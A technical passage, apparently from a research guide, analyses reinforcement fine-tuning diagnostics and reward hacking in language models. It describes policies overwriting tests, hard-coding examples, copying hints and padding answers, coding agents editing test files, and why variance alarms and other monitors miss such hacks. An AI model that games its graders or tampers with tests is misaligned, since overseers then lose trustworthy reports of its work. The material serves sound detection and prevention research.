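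A model can also become more reliable while solving a narrower range of problems. *Pass@N* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *N* attempts. For a problem with pass rate *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average Pass@1 rises from about 25% to 45%, but Pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

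The most common result in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was higher Pass@1 and lower Pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But training Qwen on mathematics raised both scores on BoxNet, a planning task that the starting model rarely solved. Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. A developer can't infer the change in Pass@1024 from the mean reward, which tracks only Pass@1.

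Across 240 questions, Qwen's 16 answers to each question used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies before training and 2.66 after. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. Training didn't necessarily create those strategies, because 16 answers can miss a strategy that the starting model rarely uses. If it used a strategy 5% of the time, 16 answers would miss it 44% of the time.

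Each run lasted only 200 steps, so these experiments provide little evidence about training that lasts for thousands. They show why continued learning needs to be tested outside the training subject. How well a scaling curve fitted to early training predicted later results depended on the training mix and the subject tested, which limits the use of these curves for prediction.

### Losing the ability to learn

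A policy might also stop improving because its network has become worse at learning, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. The model adapts to new data less efficiently than it once did, but unlike in saturation, the prompts still produce different rewards and the updates still change the weights.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports plasticity loss in GPT-style models with more than 100 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. Larger models lost plasticity later, often by many tokens, but size didn't prevent the loss. As this happened, the models' weights grew and more of their internal units became nearly inactive. The authors expect the problem to affect ordinary language models eventually.

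The experiments trained models to predict text, so they don't establish how soon reinforcement fine-tuning would cause the same problem. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* cites earlier research in which plasticity loss was especially pronounced in reinforcement learning, where the training data changes along with the policy. A developer who suspects plasticity loss can train the current policy and an earlier checkpoint on the same new prompts, chosen so that both start with similar pass rates. If only the earlier checkpoint improves, the prompts aren't the cause.

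### High variance in the slide-generation study

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) describe misreading high variance as a healthy sign. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with GRPO to make business presentations using 14 tools for tasks such as searching the web, creating a slide and reviewing the deck. They updated about 0.5% of the weights, sampled two rollouts per prompt and used no KL penalty.

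Output that the software couldn't parse as a tool call scored −2, a failed call scored −1, and a successful action received a positive score. Finished decks received a quality score between 0 and 1, which combined program checks with ratings from a language model. At step 200, the model averaged 0.724 on 48 presentation briefs, up from 0.544 before training, and completed 46 of them. The training prompts apparently came from the same 48 briefs, so the gain may not carry over to new ones.

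By step 300, the quality score and the completion rate were both zero. The model took two useful actions and then called the tool for reviewing the slide deck on all 33 remaining turns. At step 1,000, it called that tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. Every call to the tool returned success and earned a bonus of 0.01, while tools that did real work could fail and incur a penalty.

The training reward kept rising throughout. The paper gives its average, lowest and highest values for each stretch of 50 steps:

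| Steps | Average | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.95 | −1.19 | −0.75 | 0.44 |
| 150–199 | −0.66 | −1.06 | −0.25 | 0.81 |
| 200–249 | −0.59 | −0.88 | −0.19 | 0.69 |
| 300–349 | −0.24 | −0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 400–449 | −0.11 | −0.31 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

The researchers first took the high variance around step 300 as evidence that the model was still trying different approaches. When they tested the checkpoint, they found that the variation came from behaviour left over from the starting model. The highest rewards came from successful calls to the review tool, not from making slides.

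The table contains no variances, but the range is a rough substitute. It was 0.69 both just after step 200, when the model worked, and just after step 300, when it no longer did. The range narrowed only after the model had become useless, so an alarm for falling variance would have fired too late. The rise in variance before step 200 accompanied real improvement. The paper recommends checkpoints from steps 100 to 300 as starting points because of their high variance, even though the checkpoint at step 300 scored zero.

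Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the collapse on the missing KL penalty, the bonus for harmless actions and the small groups. When a group has only two rollouts and their scores differ, GRPO's advantages are always 1 and −1, so a tiny bonus could move the policy as strongly as a large difference in quality. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't repeat the run with a penalty or larger groups, so the study doesn't show which change would have prevented the collapse.

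### Policy drift

*Policy drift* is the distance between the current policy and the one that training started from. The usual measure is KL divergence. For a prompt *x*, with π as the current policy and π₀ as the starting one, it is

KL = average over answers *y* from π of log [π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y* | *x*)]

The KL uses the natural logarithm. If the current policy makes each of its answers ten times as likely as the starting model does, the KL is log 10, or about 2.3.

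Honest learning requires drift. To raise the pass rate on a prompt from *p* to *q*, a policy must move by at least

*q* log(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

Raising the pass rate from 5% to 50% requires a KL divergence from the starting model of at least 0.83, and raising it from 5% to 95% requires at least 2.65. The actual KL is usually higher because the policy also changes in ways that don't affect whether it passes, such as its wording.

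The same minimum KL applies to reward hacking. Suppose the starting policy writes a correct date-sorting function in 5% of its rollouts and overwrites the tests in another 5%. Raising either behaviour to 95% requires a KL of at least 2.65, so we can't tell from the KL which one the policy learned.

In long projects, the measured KL depends on which model is treated as the starting point. If a developer restarts training from a newly fine-tuned model, as Microsoft AI did, and measures KL from that model, KL returns to zero even though the policy is still far from the original model.

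### The over-optimisation curve

*Over-optimisation* occurs when training continues to raise the proxy reward after the true quality of the answers has started to fall. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, because an over-optimised model also gets a high proxy reward on new prompts.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models as proxies, then trained GPT-3 policies to maximise the proxies' scores. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

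true reward = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* come from the fit. The formula sets the starting policy's reward to zero, and probably doesn't hold very close to the start.

The curve peaks when log *d* = *a* ÷ *b* − 1. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the peak is at log *d* = 1.5, so *d* is about 4.5 and the KL is about 20:

| KL | *d* | True reward |
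|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 36 | 6 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

At a KL of 148, all the true gains have disappeared. The peak is very sensitive to *b*. Lowering *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL of about 20 to about 106. In the experiments, larger proxy reward models had a smaller *b*, so policies trained against them could drift further from the starting model before quality fell.

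Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher and continue to do so after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy don't explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain. With a true variance of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.2, that share is 80%, so true quality keeps rising as the proxy rises.

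These results are now mainly a historical reference point, but later work supports parts of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the same formula to methods that learn directly from preferences and showed that over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

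Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the useful amount of drift depends on how much preference data trained the proxy. In their theoretical model, the true gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible answers, *K* is the KL, *M* is the number of preference comparisons, and *p* is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If we take *p* as 1 for simplicity, 3,000 comparisons support a KL of about 8.7, and 300,000 support about 13.3. A hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only about 24%. Beyond the supported KL, more drift can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

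In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. However, Aouad and colleagues tested it with best-of-*N* sampling, which generates *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and by directly reweighting the starting policy's answers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-*N* for a similar gain, so 13.3 isn't a suitable limit for a GRPO run.

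Published sources disagree about whether a stronger KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL. Lambert writes that it does. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward at a given KL was the same with or without a penalty, and that the penalty acted like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also caution that the curve may not hold for models that can actively manipulate the proxy. A policy that overwrites its tests manipulates the proxy this way, so its true reward might fall suddenly instead of following a smooth curve. When a program correctly checks every answer, the proxy matches the objective on that task, and the true reward may have no peak.

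### What drift alone can show

A KL close to zero rules out a large average change in either direction. By the formula for minimum drift, a policy with a KL of 0.01 on a prompt can have raised its pass rate there from 5% to at most about 8.5%. But the average over all prompts can be small even when the policy has changed a lot on a few. If 1% of the prompts have a KL of 2.65 and the rest have none, the average is below 0.03, even though the policy may now hack nearly every rollout on the affected prompts.

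A high KL means that the policy has changed a great deal, and Lambert notes that a very high one can indicate a bug or a broken model. KL doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement. In the worked example, the true reward is almost the same at KLs of 9 and 36, but it is rising at 9 and falling at 36. The proxy reward can rise at both points, so a developer needs a separate measure of the intended objective to tell them apart.

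## Reward hacking and what it does to reward statistics

Some graders give a hack and a correct answer the same score, so no analysis of the rewards can tell them apart. Other graders give hacks a distinctive score, which may be visible for part of the run.

### Definitions of reward hacking

The usual formal definition comes from Skalse and colleagues (2022) and describes the reward, not the training run. As Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, restate it, a proxy reward is *hackable* if there are two policies π₁ and π₂ with

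proxy(π₂) > proxy(π₁) and true(π₂) < true(π₁)

where each term is the average reward the policy earns. Suppose one policy writes a correct date-sorting function in 40% of its rollouts, and another overwrites the tests in 60% and never writes a correct function. The second earns more proxy reward and less true reward, so the test suite is hackable, even if no training run ever finds the trick. A grader that accepts a single wrong answer is hackable in the same way if some policy can give that answer every time. The definition therefore can't tell a developer whether a particular run has gone wrong.

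Moya and colleagues apply the same comparison to two moments in one run. Reward hacking has occurred if the proxy reward is higher at the later moment and correctness is lower. With a pass/fail grader that never rejects a correct answer, let *p* be the share of answers that the grader accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correctness is then *p*(1 − *q*). Under gradient flow, they prove, a run contains reward hacking exactly when, at some point,

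*p* × (rate at which *q* rises) > (1 − *q*) × (rate at which *p* rises)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the grader accepts more answers.

Suppose a policy starts with 60% acceptance, and a fifth of its accepted answers are hacks, so it is correct 48% of the time and hacks 12% of the time. If acceptance rises to 80% and half the accepted answers are hacks, correctness falls to 40%, which counts as reward hacking under this definition. If only 30% of the accepted answers are hacks, the policy hacks 24% of the time, twice as often as before, but correctness rises to 56%. The second case doesn't meet the definition, even though the policy earns some of its reward through a flaw. Published hacking rates are hard to compare because some researchers count hacked rollouts and others look for falling quality.

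### Overfitting and grader noise

Overfitting and grader noise can also make the training reward a poor guide to quality. Three checks distinguish them from hacking:

| Problem | Same grader, new prompts | Same answers, graded again | Careful check of high-scoring training answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Score is much lower | Same scores | Mostly correct |
| Grader noise | Similar score | Scores change | Some errors, with no common cause |
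| Reward hacking | Score is still high | Same scores | Many share the same fault |

Hard-coding the examples in a programming problem is a reward hack if the grader tests only those examples. It looks like overfitting because the code memorises a few cases, but the policy can do the same with the examples in any new problem.

The policy can't exploit random grading errors, because it can't influence them. But if the test server counts a timeout as a pass, slow code passes more often than it should, and training will favour slow code.

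### Why pass/fail rewards can't reveal a hack

With pass/fail rewards, the argument has two premises:

1. The grader returns 1 when it accepts an answer and 0 when it rejects one. If it accepts a share *p* of the policy's answers to a prompt, each reward for that prompt is like a coin flip that gives 1 with probability *p*. The mean, the variance and every other property of the rewards then depend on *p* alone.
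2. The grader accepts a successful hack just as it accepts a correct answer. So *p* is the share of correct answers plus the share of hacks, if the grader rejects no correct answers.

Two policies with the same acceptance rate on every prompt therefore produce the same reward distribution, regardless of what share of their accepted answers are hacks. No statistic computed from those rewards can distinguish the policies.

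For example, one policy writes a correct date-sorting function in 70% of its rollouts. Another writes a correct function in 10% and passes by overwriting the tests in another 60%. Both have a mean reward of 0.7 and a within-prompt variance of 0.21, and both produce a group of eight identical rewards about 6% of the time. Because their reward distributions are identical, no statistical test on the rewards alone can distinguish the two policies, however large the sample.

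A sudden rise in acceptance across many prompts might still suggest a hack, since one trick can work on every coding problem. But acceptance can also jump when a policy learns the required answer format. A developer needs to know something about the prompts, such as how hard they are, as well as the rewards, to judge that the jump is implausible.

Moya and colleagues prove a broader result for a monitor that has the complete training record (prompts, answers, verdicts, weights, probabilities and gradients). Correctness affects training only through the grader's verdicts, so the software would have produced the same record if every accepted answer had been correct. A monitor that uses only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often whether or not every accepted answer is correct, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

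This broader result is a worst case because it allows any definition of correctness consistent with the grader's rejections, even one under which overwriting the tests counts as a correct way to sort dates. A developer who reads the rollouts can immediately reject that definition, but only by knowing what the task was meant to achieve, so reading rollouts is still useful. The simpler argument about pass/fail rewards holds without this qualification, because a list of ones and zeros doesn't show how the model attempted the task.

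The same reasoning applies to attempts to suppress hacking without outside information. Suppose the labels for hacks and correct answers were swapped. The training record would stay the same, but any update that previously removed only hacks would now remove only correct answers. Moya and colleagues conclude that no method using the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct answers.

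### Nearly equal rewards, opposite results

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task with a planted flaw. Each prompt contained six digits and a table for replacing each digit with two digits, so the correct answer had 12 digits. The grader checked only the last two. The prompt also included a hint with a wrong beginning but the correct last two digits, so a policy could pass by copying the hint.

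The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the grader would reject. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with two prompts and eight rollouts per prompt in each round. Another version added *audits*, which revealed whether accepted answers were really correct, and used the results to push down the probability of hacks. The table gives the test results, averaged over five seeds for the trained models, with the batch variance that follows from the acceptance rate:

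| Policy | Accepted | Correct | Hacks | Batch variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% | 0.21 |
| After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0.006 |
| After GRPO with audits | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% | 0.011 |

The trained model with the slightly higher reward is almost always wrong, but judged by reward alone, both models appear to have mastered the task. Acceptance is close to 100% for both, and the variance has fallen almost to zero, as it does when training saturates. In the run without audits, a developer who took falling variance as a sign that learning was complete would have stopped training and released a policy that copies hints.

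In all five GRPO runs without audits, acceptance rose and correctness fell. When audits covered only a quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, the model still reached 95.2% correctness. But the task is artificial, the researchers had taught the model to hack before reinforcement learning began, and the test used only 32 prompts with four answers to each. The experiment shows that reward can rise while correctness falls, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

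### Graded rewards and the variance alarm

A graded reward can take many values, so a hack may earn a score that honest answers rarely get. Suppose a judge's scores for honest answers average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, on every prompt, and a hack always scores 0.95. If *h* is the hacked share, the variance is

(1 − *h*) × 0.1² + *h*(1 − *h*) × 0.35²

The first term is the variation among the honest answers. The second comes from the 0.35 gap between the average honest score and the hack's score.

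| Hacked share | Mean reward | Variance | Multiple of the starting variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| 24% | 0.68 | 0.030 | 3.0 |
| 46% | 0.76 | 0.036 | 3.6 |
| 68% | 0.84 | 0.030 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The warning in rlwatch fires when reward variance exceeds three times the baseline, which happens only while the share of hacked rollouts is between about 24% and 68%. The critical alert, set at six times the baseline, never fires. When more than 92% of rollouts are hacked, the variance is lower than it was before any hacking, and it reaches zero when all of them are.

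How long the warning lasts depends on how fast the hack spreads. If the ratio of hacked to honest rollouts doubles every 10 steps, the hacked share takes about 50 steps to grow from 1% to 24%, and the warning then stays active for about 27 steps. A developer who checks only whether the warning is currently active could miss it.

rlwatch can also miss a hack that appears while it is measuring the baseline, because the hack then becomes part of the baseline. If 2% of rollouts hack during that window, the baseline variance is 0.0122. The warning would then require three times that, or 0.0366. This is just above the highest variance the mixture can reach, so the warning never fires.

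The increase in variance also depends on the hack's score. For the variance to triple, the hack must score at least 3.15 honest standard deviations above the honest average, or about 0.915 here. A hack that always scores 0.8 raises the variance by at most 56%. A sixfold increase would require a score 4.7 standard deviations above the average, or about 1.07, which is impossible because the scale ends at 1.

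The calculation assumes that the hack spreads evenly over all prompts. If the policy instead switches completely to hacking on one prompt after another, batch variance still follows the same table, but within-prompt variance only falls, because each prompt's rollouts are either all honest or all hacked. An alarm that triggers when within-prompt variance rises would then never go off.

Von Csefalvay argues that a sudden fall in the standard deviation suggests a shortcut, which fits the second half of the table. His proposed alert, for a standard deviation below 0.05, would fire here only after about 98% of rollouts had begun to hack. By then, the policy has mostly learned the hack, so the alert comes too late to prevent it.

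Suppose the policy instead learns a legitimate method, sorting dates with a reliable library function, and the judge gives every such answer 0.95. As the method spreads, the mean, the variance and the whole distribution of scores change exactly as they did with the hack. Any alarm based on these scores that catches the hack therefore also fires for the legitimate method, at the same step. Ordinary improvement can set off the variance alarm with graded rewards, just as it can with pass/fail rewards.

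### The test for two peaks

The library's other check, Hartigan's dip test, measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest distribution with a single peak. In the example, the honest answers form a broad peak around 0.6, and the hacks form a spike at 0.95.

If the honest scores are normally distributed, a rough calculation for 200 rewards suggests that the test fires from a hacked share of under 10% to just under 80%. It can therefore detect hacking much earlier than the variance alarm, and it needs no baseline from the start of the run. It stops firing when nearly all the rewards are hacked, because the few remaining honest scores no longer form a noticeable second peak.

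The dip test also can't distinguish hacking from the honest discovery, which creates an identical spike. It works badly with rewards that take only a few values, because it assumes continuous scores. Pass/fail rewards form two clusters, and with 200 of them, the test usually gives a warning when the pass rate is between 10% and 90%. A judge who uses five fixed grades can also trigger a warning without any hacking.

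Silence from either alarm is poor evidence that a policy is honest, especially late in a run.

### Hacks that score like good answers

The mixture example makes hacking easier for the alarms to detect because the hack has a distinct score. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that real hacks may not have one. They studied three ways to exploit a learned reward model: agreeing with users who are wrong, padding answers, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, genuine and exploitative answers overlapped heavily at rewards above 0.85. In their analysis, that range contained 74 exploits and 32 genuine answers for agreement, 109 and 10 for padding, and 303 and 2 for coding.

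In another comparison, 500 genuine answers had an average reward of 0.91 and 500 exploits had an average of 0.89. The averages are less informative than the overlap because the researchers included only answers and exploits with rewards above 0.85, which forced the averages close together.

Beigi and colleagues also found that hacking spread through a growing share of outputs instead of changing all of them slightly. By the end, 26% of outputs in the agreement task, 40% in the padding task and 42% in the coding task combined a high reward with signs of exploitation. This supports one assumption behind rlwatch's alarms, that some rollouts use an exploit while others don't. The alarms also assume that exploits score differently, which the overlap undermines.

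Suppose a policy's genuine answers average 0.90 and its exploits 0.89, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. When half the rollouts are exploits, the variance is less than 3% higher than with none and the scores still have a single peak, so neither alarm would go off. A classifier that Beigi and colleagues trained on the reward model's internal activations separated genuine answers from exploits, so the activations contained information for identifying exploits that the final score lacked.

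A higher score can even make a hack more likely. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward depended only on whether the model refused and on the form of the answer. For ambiguous questions, refusing earned 2 points and answering 0.5, so the reward favoured refusal regardless of what the image showed.

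That reward rose as the 2-billion-parameter model trained, but a larger model's ratings of its answers fell to about one point below those of the supervised starting model on a ten-point scale. The larger model classified 42.6% of the outputs as hacks. The share was higher among outputs that earned more proxy reward than the starting model's answer to the same question. Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in the 32-billion-parameter model, and also with a better reward that compared answers with a reference solution. Because a language model rated the answers instead of people, some of the measured hacking may reflect that model's biases.

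### Whether normalising rewards promotes hacking

Two papers reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, σ, promotes hacking.

Wang, Li and colleagues (*Pref-GRPO*, 2025) attribute reward hacking in image generation to dividing by σ. They trained FLUX.1-dev with eight images per prompt and a reward model that scored each image separately. Similar images got nearly the same score, so σ was small and dividing by it turned trivial differences into large advantages, an effect they call *illusory advantage*. Training with HPSv2 as the reward model produced oversaturated images, and training with UnifiedReward produced unnaturally dark ones, while the scores kept rising.

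Their alternative compares the images in pairs and uses each image's win rate as its reward. On UniGenBench, their test of how well images match prompts, this raised the overall score from 61.3 to 69.5. Training with UnifiedReward raised it to 63.6, and training with HPSv2 lowered it to 58.8.

Yao and colleagues credit the same division with protecting against hacking. They designed a reward that practically invited it, worth 5 points for one exact refusal phrase, 1 for answers that contained "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for other answers, with a further penalty for length. The share of outputs classified as hacks varied with the algorithm:

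| Algorithm | Hacks across models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2%, 48.5% and 45.5% respectively |

They describe GRPO as the most consistently resistant to reward hacking, although DAPO had fewer hacks in the largest of these models. They say GRPO resists hacking because its normalisation dilutes extreme rewards.

Both claims might be true because the reward scales differ. Dividing by σ enlarges reward differences when σ is below 1 and shrinks them when it is above 1. If eight image scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, dividing by it multiplies every difference by 50. In a group where one answer earns 5 and the other seven earn −1, σ is about 2, so the differences are roughly halved. The refusal phrase then has an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO. Its advantage is 6 under RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other rollouts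 and doesn't divide by σ.

Dividing by σ also changes the effect of a KL penalty applied separately from the reward. Relative to the penalty, the reward counts for about half as much as it would without the division when σ is near 2, and 50 times as much when σ is 0.02. Normalisation could therefore discourage an exploit that increases reward by a very large amount and encourage one that increases it by a tiny but consistent amount.

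The experiments don't establish that normalisation caused either result. Wang and colleagues' method still divides the win rates by their standard deviation, so its advantages are about as large as before. The differences behind those advantages now come from a separate model that decides which of two images is better. The improvement is evidence for using comparisons instead of separate scores, but it doesn't show how GRPO would behave without the division.

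The evidence from Yao and colleagues has a similar gap. Their RLOO runs included the KL penalty in the reward, so RLOO and GRPO differed in more than normalisation. DAPO's listed settings differ from GRPO's only in the loss function and clipping, which implies that it used the same normalisation. DAPO still hacked as often as RLOO in the smallest model, so normalisation alone can't be enough to prevent hacking. GRPO's reward rose most slowly in that model and every run lasted two epochs, so GRPO might have hacked as often with longer training.

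A direct test would be to train on both kinds of reward, with and without the division by σ, and keep everything else unchanged. Without that test, the difference in reward scale is a plausible explanation. A developer can at least check the typical σ in the log to see whether GRPO is enlarging or shrinking the differences between rewards.

### When hacking becomes dominant

A rare hack can spread quickly because the policy trains on its own answers. Moya and colleagues divide the pressure on the share of hacks among accepted answers into two parts. The first, *hack bias*, grows with that share because more of the reward signal then comes from hacks. The second, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, occurs when learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to correct answers. For example, a policy that learns to inspect the test files may get better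 at writing functions but improve even more at overwriting the tests. Leakage can also be negative, and if it outweighs hack bias, the share of hacks falls.

In simulations with a very simple policy, whether correctness rose or fell depended on the share of accepted answers that were hacks at the start, with everything else held the same. Correctness rose throughout when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%.

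The starting rate was a much poorer guide in a large set of real training runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs with 33 training recipes and more than 19 million rollouts. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with one of two loopholes. One let the policy supply its own version of the function that runs the tests, and the other let code pass by working only on the examples in the prompt. The policy earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and another 3 for passing the full tests or exploiting the loophole, so a correct program and a successful hack both earned 3.5.

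Deng and colleagues define the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half the rollouts are labeled as hacking. This label is broader than the hacked share because, in the loophole with the replaced test function, it also covers failed attempts and correct programs that come with a harmful test function. The onset can therefore come before half the rollouts earn their reward by hacking.

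A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach the onset than one that rarely hacked. Repeated runs with the same recipe also differed. One reason may be that the shortcut that is most common at first is not the one that spreads. With the loophole for visible examples, incorrect programs that happened to pass them were fairly common at first and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

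The order of the prompts had a large effect. Starting with easy prompts, a common choice, led to an earlier onset of hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard prompts until late in training, and that on those prompts few correct answers compete with the hacks. GRPO's advantages fit this explanation. In a group of eight rollouts, a hack has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only success, but only 0.38 if six honest rollouts also pass.

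More rollouts per prompt also made hacking start earlier. If the policy hacks a prompt in 0.5% of its attempts, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one hack about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 27% of the time, so larger groups give more chances to find and reinforce the hack. But the comparison counts training steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many rollouts as one with 16. Hacking that starts at an earlier step may therefore not start after fewer total rollouts.

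Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict the onset. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other response. It learns from completed runs how a success on one prompt changes behaviour on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, used it to predict the onset under eight recipes for the larger one, and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe.

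The simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average across the eight recipes. Using five real runs of the target recipe to predict the median of the other five gave an average error of 23.5%, which indicates how much the onset varies by chance. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, had zero error under both methods, probably because runs that never reach the onset are counted as reaching it at the final step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error was 12.9%.

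Four prompt orders chosen with the simulator delayed the real onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. Before the onset, training with these orders also produced correct programs without hacking 4.7% more often in relative terms.

Fitting the simulator requires runs in which every rollout is labeled correct, hacked or neither. Deng and colleagues obtained the labels by running the full tests and, for the first loophole, checking whether the policy's own test function accepted bad code or rejected good code. They could not have labeled the rollouts from the rewards alone, because a correct program and a successful hack both earned 3.5.

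## Evidence beyond the reward that separates learning from hacking

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) gives the example of a flawed grader, which can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. To tell the two apart, a developer needs information that the reward doesn't contain. Each check below assumes that hacks differ from honest answers in a particular way, such as failing new test cases or needing less reasoning, and works only on hacks that differ in that way.

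### Hidden tests and stronger graders

*Hidden tests* are tests that don't count toward the reward. In the date-sorting example, a developer could write 20 extra tests, store them where the policy's code can't reach them, and later run a sample of finished solutions against them. A working function would pass, while code that overwrote the training tests or works only on the dates in them would fail. For tasks without tests, the developer can use a stronger grader in the same way, such as a more capable language model with a reference solution or a specialist who reads the answer.

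The usual measure of hacking is the gap between the share of solutions that pass the visible tests and the share that pass all the tests. *hacktrace* (2026) reports this gap for ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. In the seven runs that ended in hacking, 90% to 100% of solutions passed the visible tests, but only 1.7% passed all the tests. Two other runs collapsed and passed nothing, so their gap was zero. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if the pass rate is well above zero.

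Moderate gaps are harder to interpret. In another ten runs, with one setting changed, *hacktrace* classes a run with a 25-percentage-point gap as honest and one with a 33-point gap as hacking. Honest code can also produce a gap, for example if it handles ordinary dates correctly but fails on leap years. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't proof of hacking. It uses a monitor that receives both sets of tests and flags a solution only if the code copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed values designed to pass them.

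Held-out tests also miss some hacks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, describes three cases in which Claude Code used a heuristic that passed both the visible and the held-out tests without solving the general problem. The held-out tests had the same poor coverage as the visible ones. In another case, Gemini's solution passed the held-out tests, but Gemini had also edited the test file, which the benchmark counts as hacking. Reading the code would reveal both kinds of hack.

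### How many rollouts to check

Stronger checks cost more, so developers usually apply them to a sample. Suppose a share *h* of all rollouts are hacks. The probability that *n* randomly chosen rollouts contain no hacks is

(1 − *h*)^*n*

If *h* is 1% and *n* is 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. A developer who finds no hacks in 300 rollouts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the hack rate is below about 1%. A useful shortcut is that the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*:

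| Rollouts checked, all clean | Upper limit on the hack rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 300 turns out to be a hack, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the check catches every hack. If it catches only half of them, 300 clean results limit the true rate to 2%, not 1%. The calculation also assumes that the rollouts are independent, so they should come from different prompts. Suppose a developer instead checks 19 complete groups of 16 rollouts, or 304 in all, and the policy hacks either every rollout of a prompt or none. The sample then contains only 19 independent observations, so even if all of them are clean, the policy could still be hacking up to 15% of prompts.

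Failed rollouts add little information about hacking. *Countdown-Code* calculates the hack rate only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails every test would otherwise have a hack rate of zero. If 20% of rollouts pass, a random sample of 300 contains about 60 passing ones, and finding no hacks among them gives an upper bound of about 5% of passing rollouts. Finding none in 300 passing rollouts lowers the bound to 1%, or 0.2% of all rollouts.

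The limit applies only to the policy that produced the sample. In the earlier example, the ratio of hacked to honest rollouts doubles every 10 steps. If a developer checks 300 rollouts every 10 steps, a check made when 1% of rollouts are hacked has about a 5% chance of missing the hack. The next check, when 2% are hacked, has only about a 0.2% chance of missing it.

### Reasoning effort

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If a policy has found a shortcut, it may already have its answer before it writes any reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a detector on this idea called TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. It works as follows:

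1. Take a finished rollout and cut its reasoning off at several points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through.
2. At each cut, make the model answer immediately. For maths problems, the researchers sampled five answers per cut.
3. Score the answers with the training grader and average the scores at each cut.
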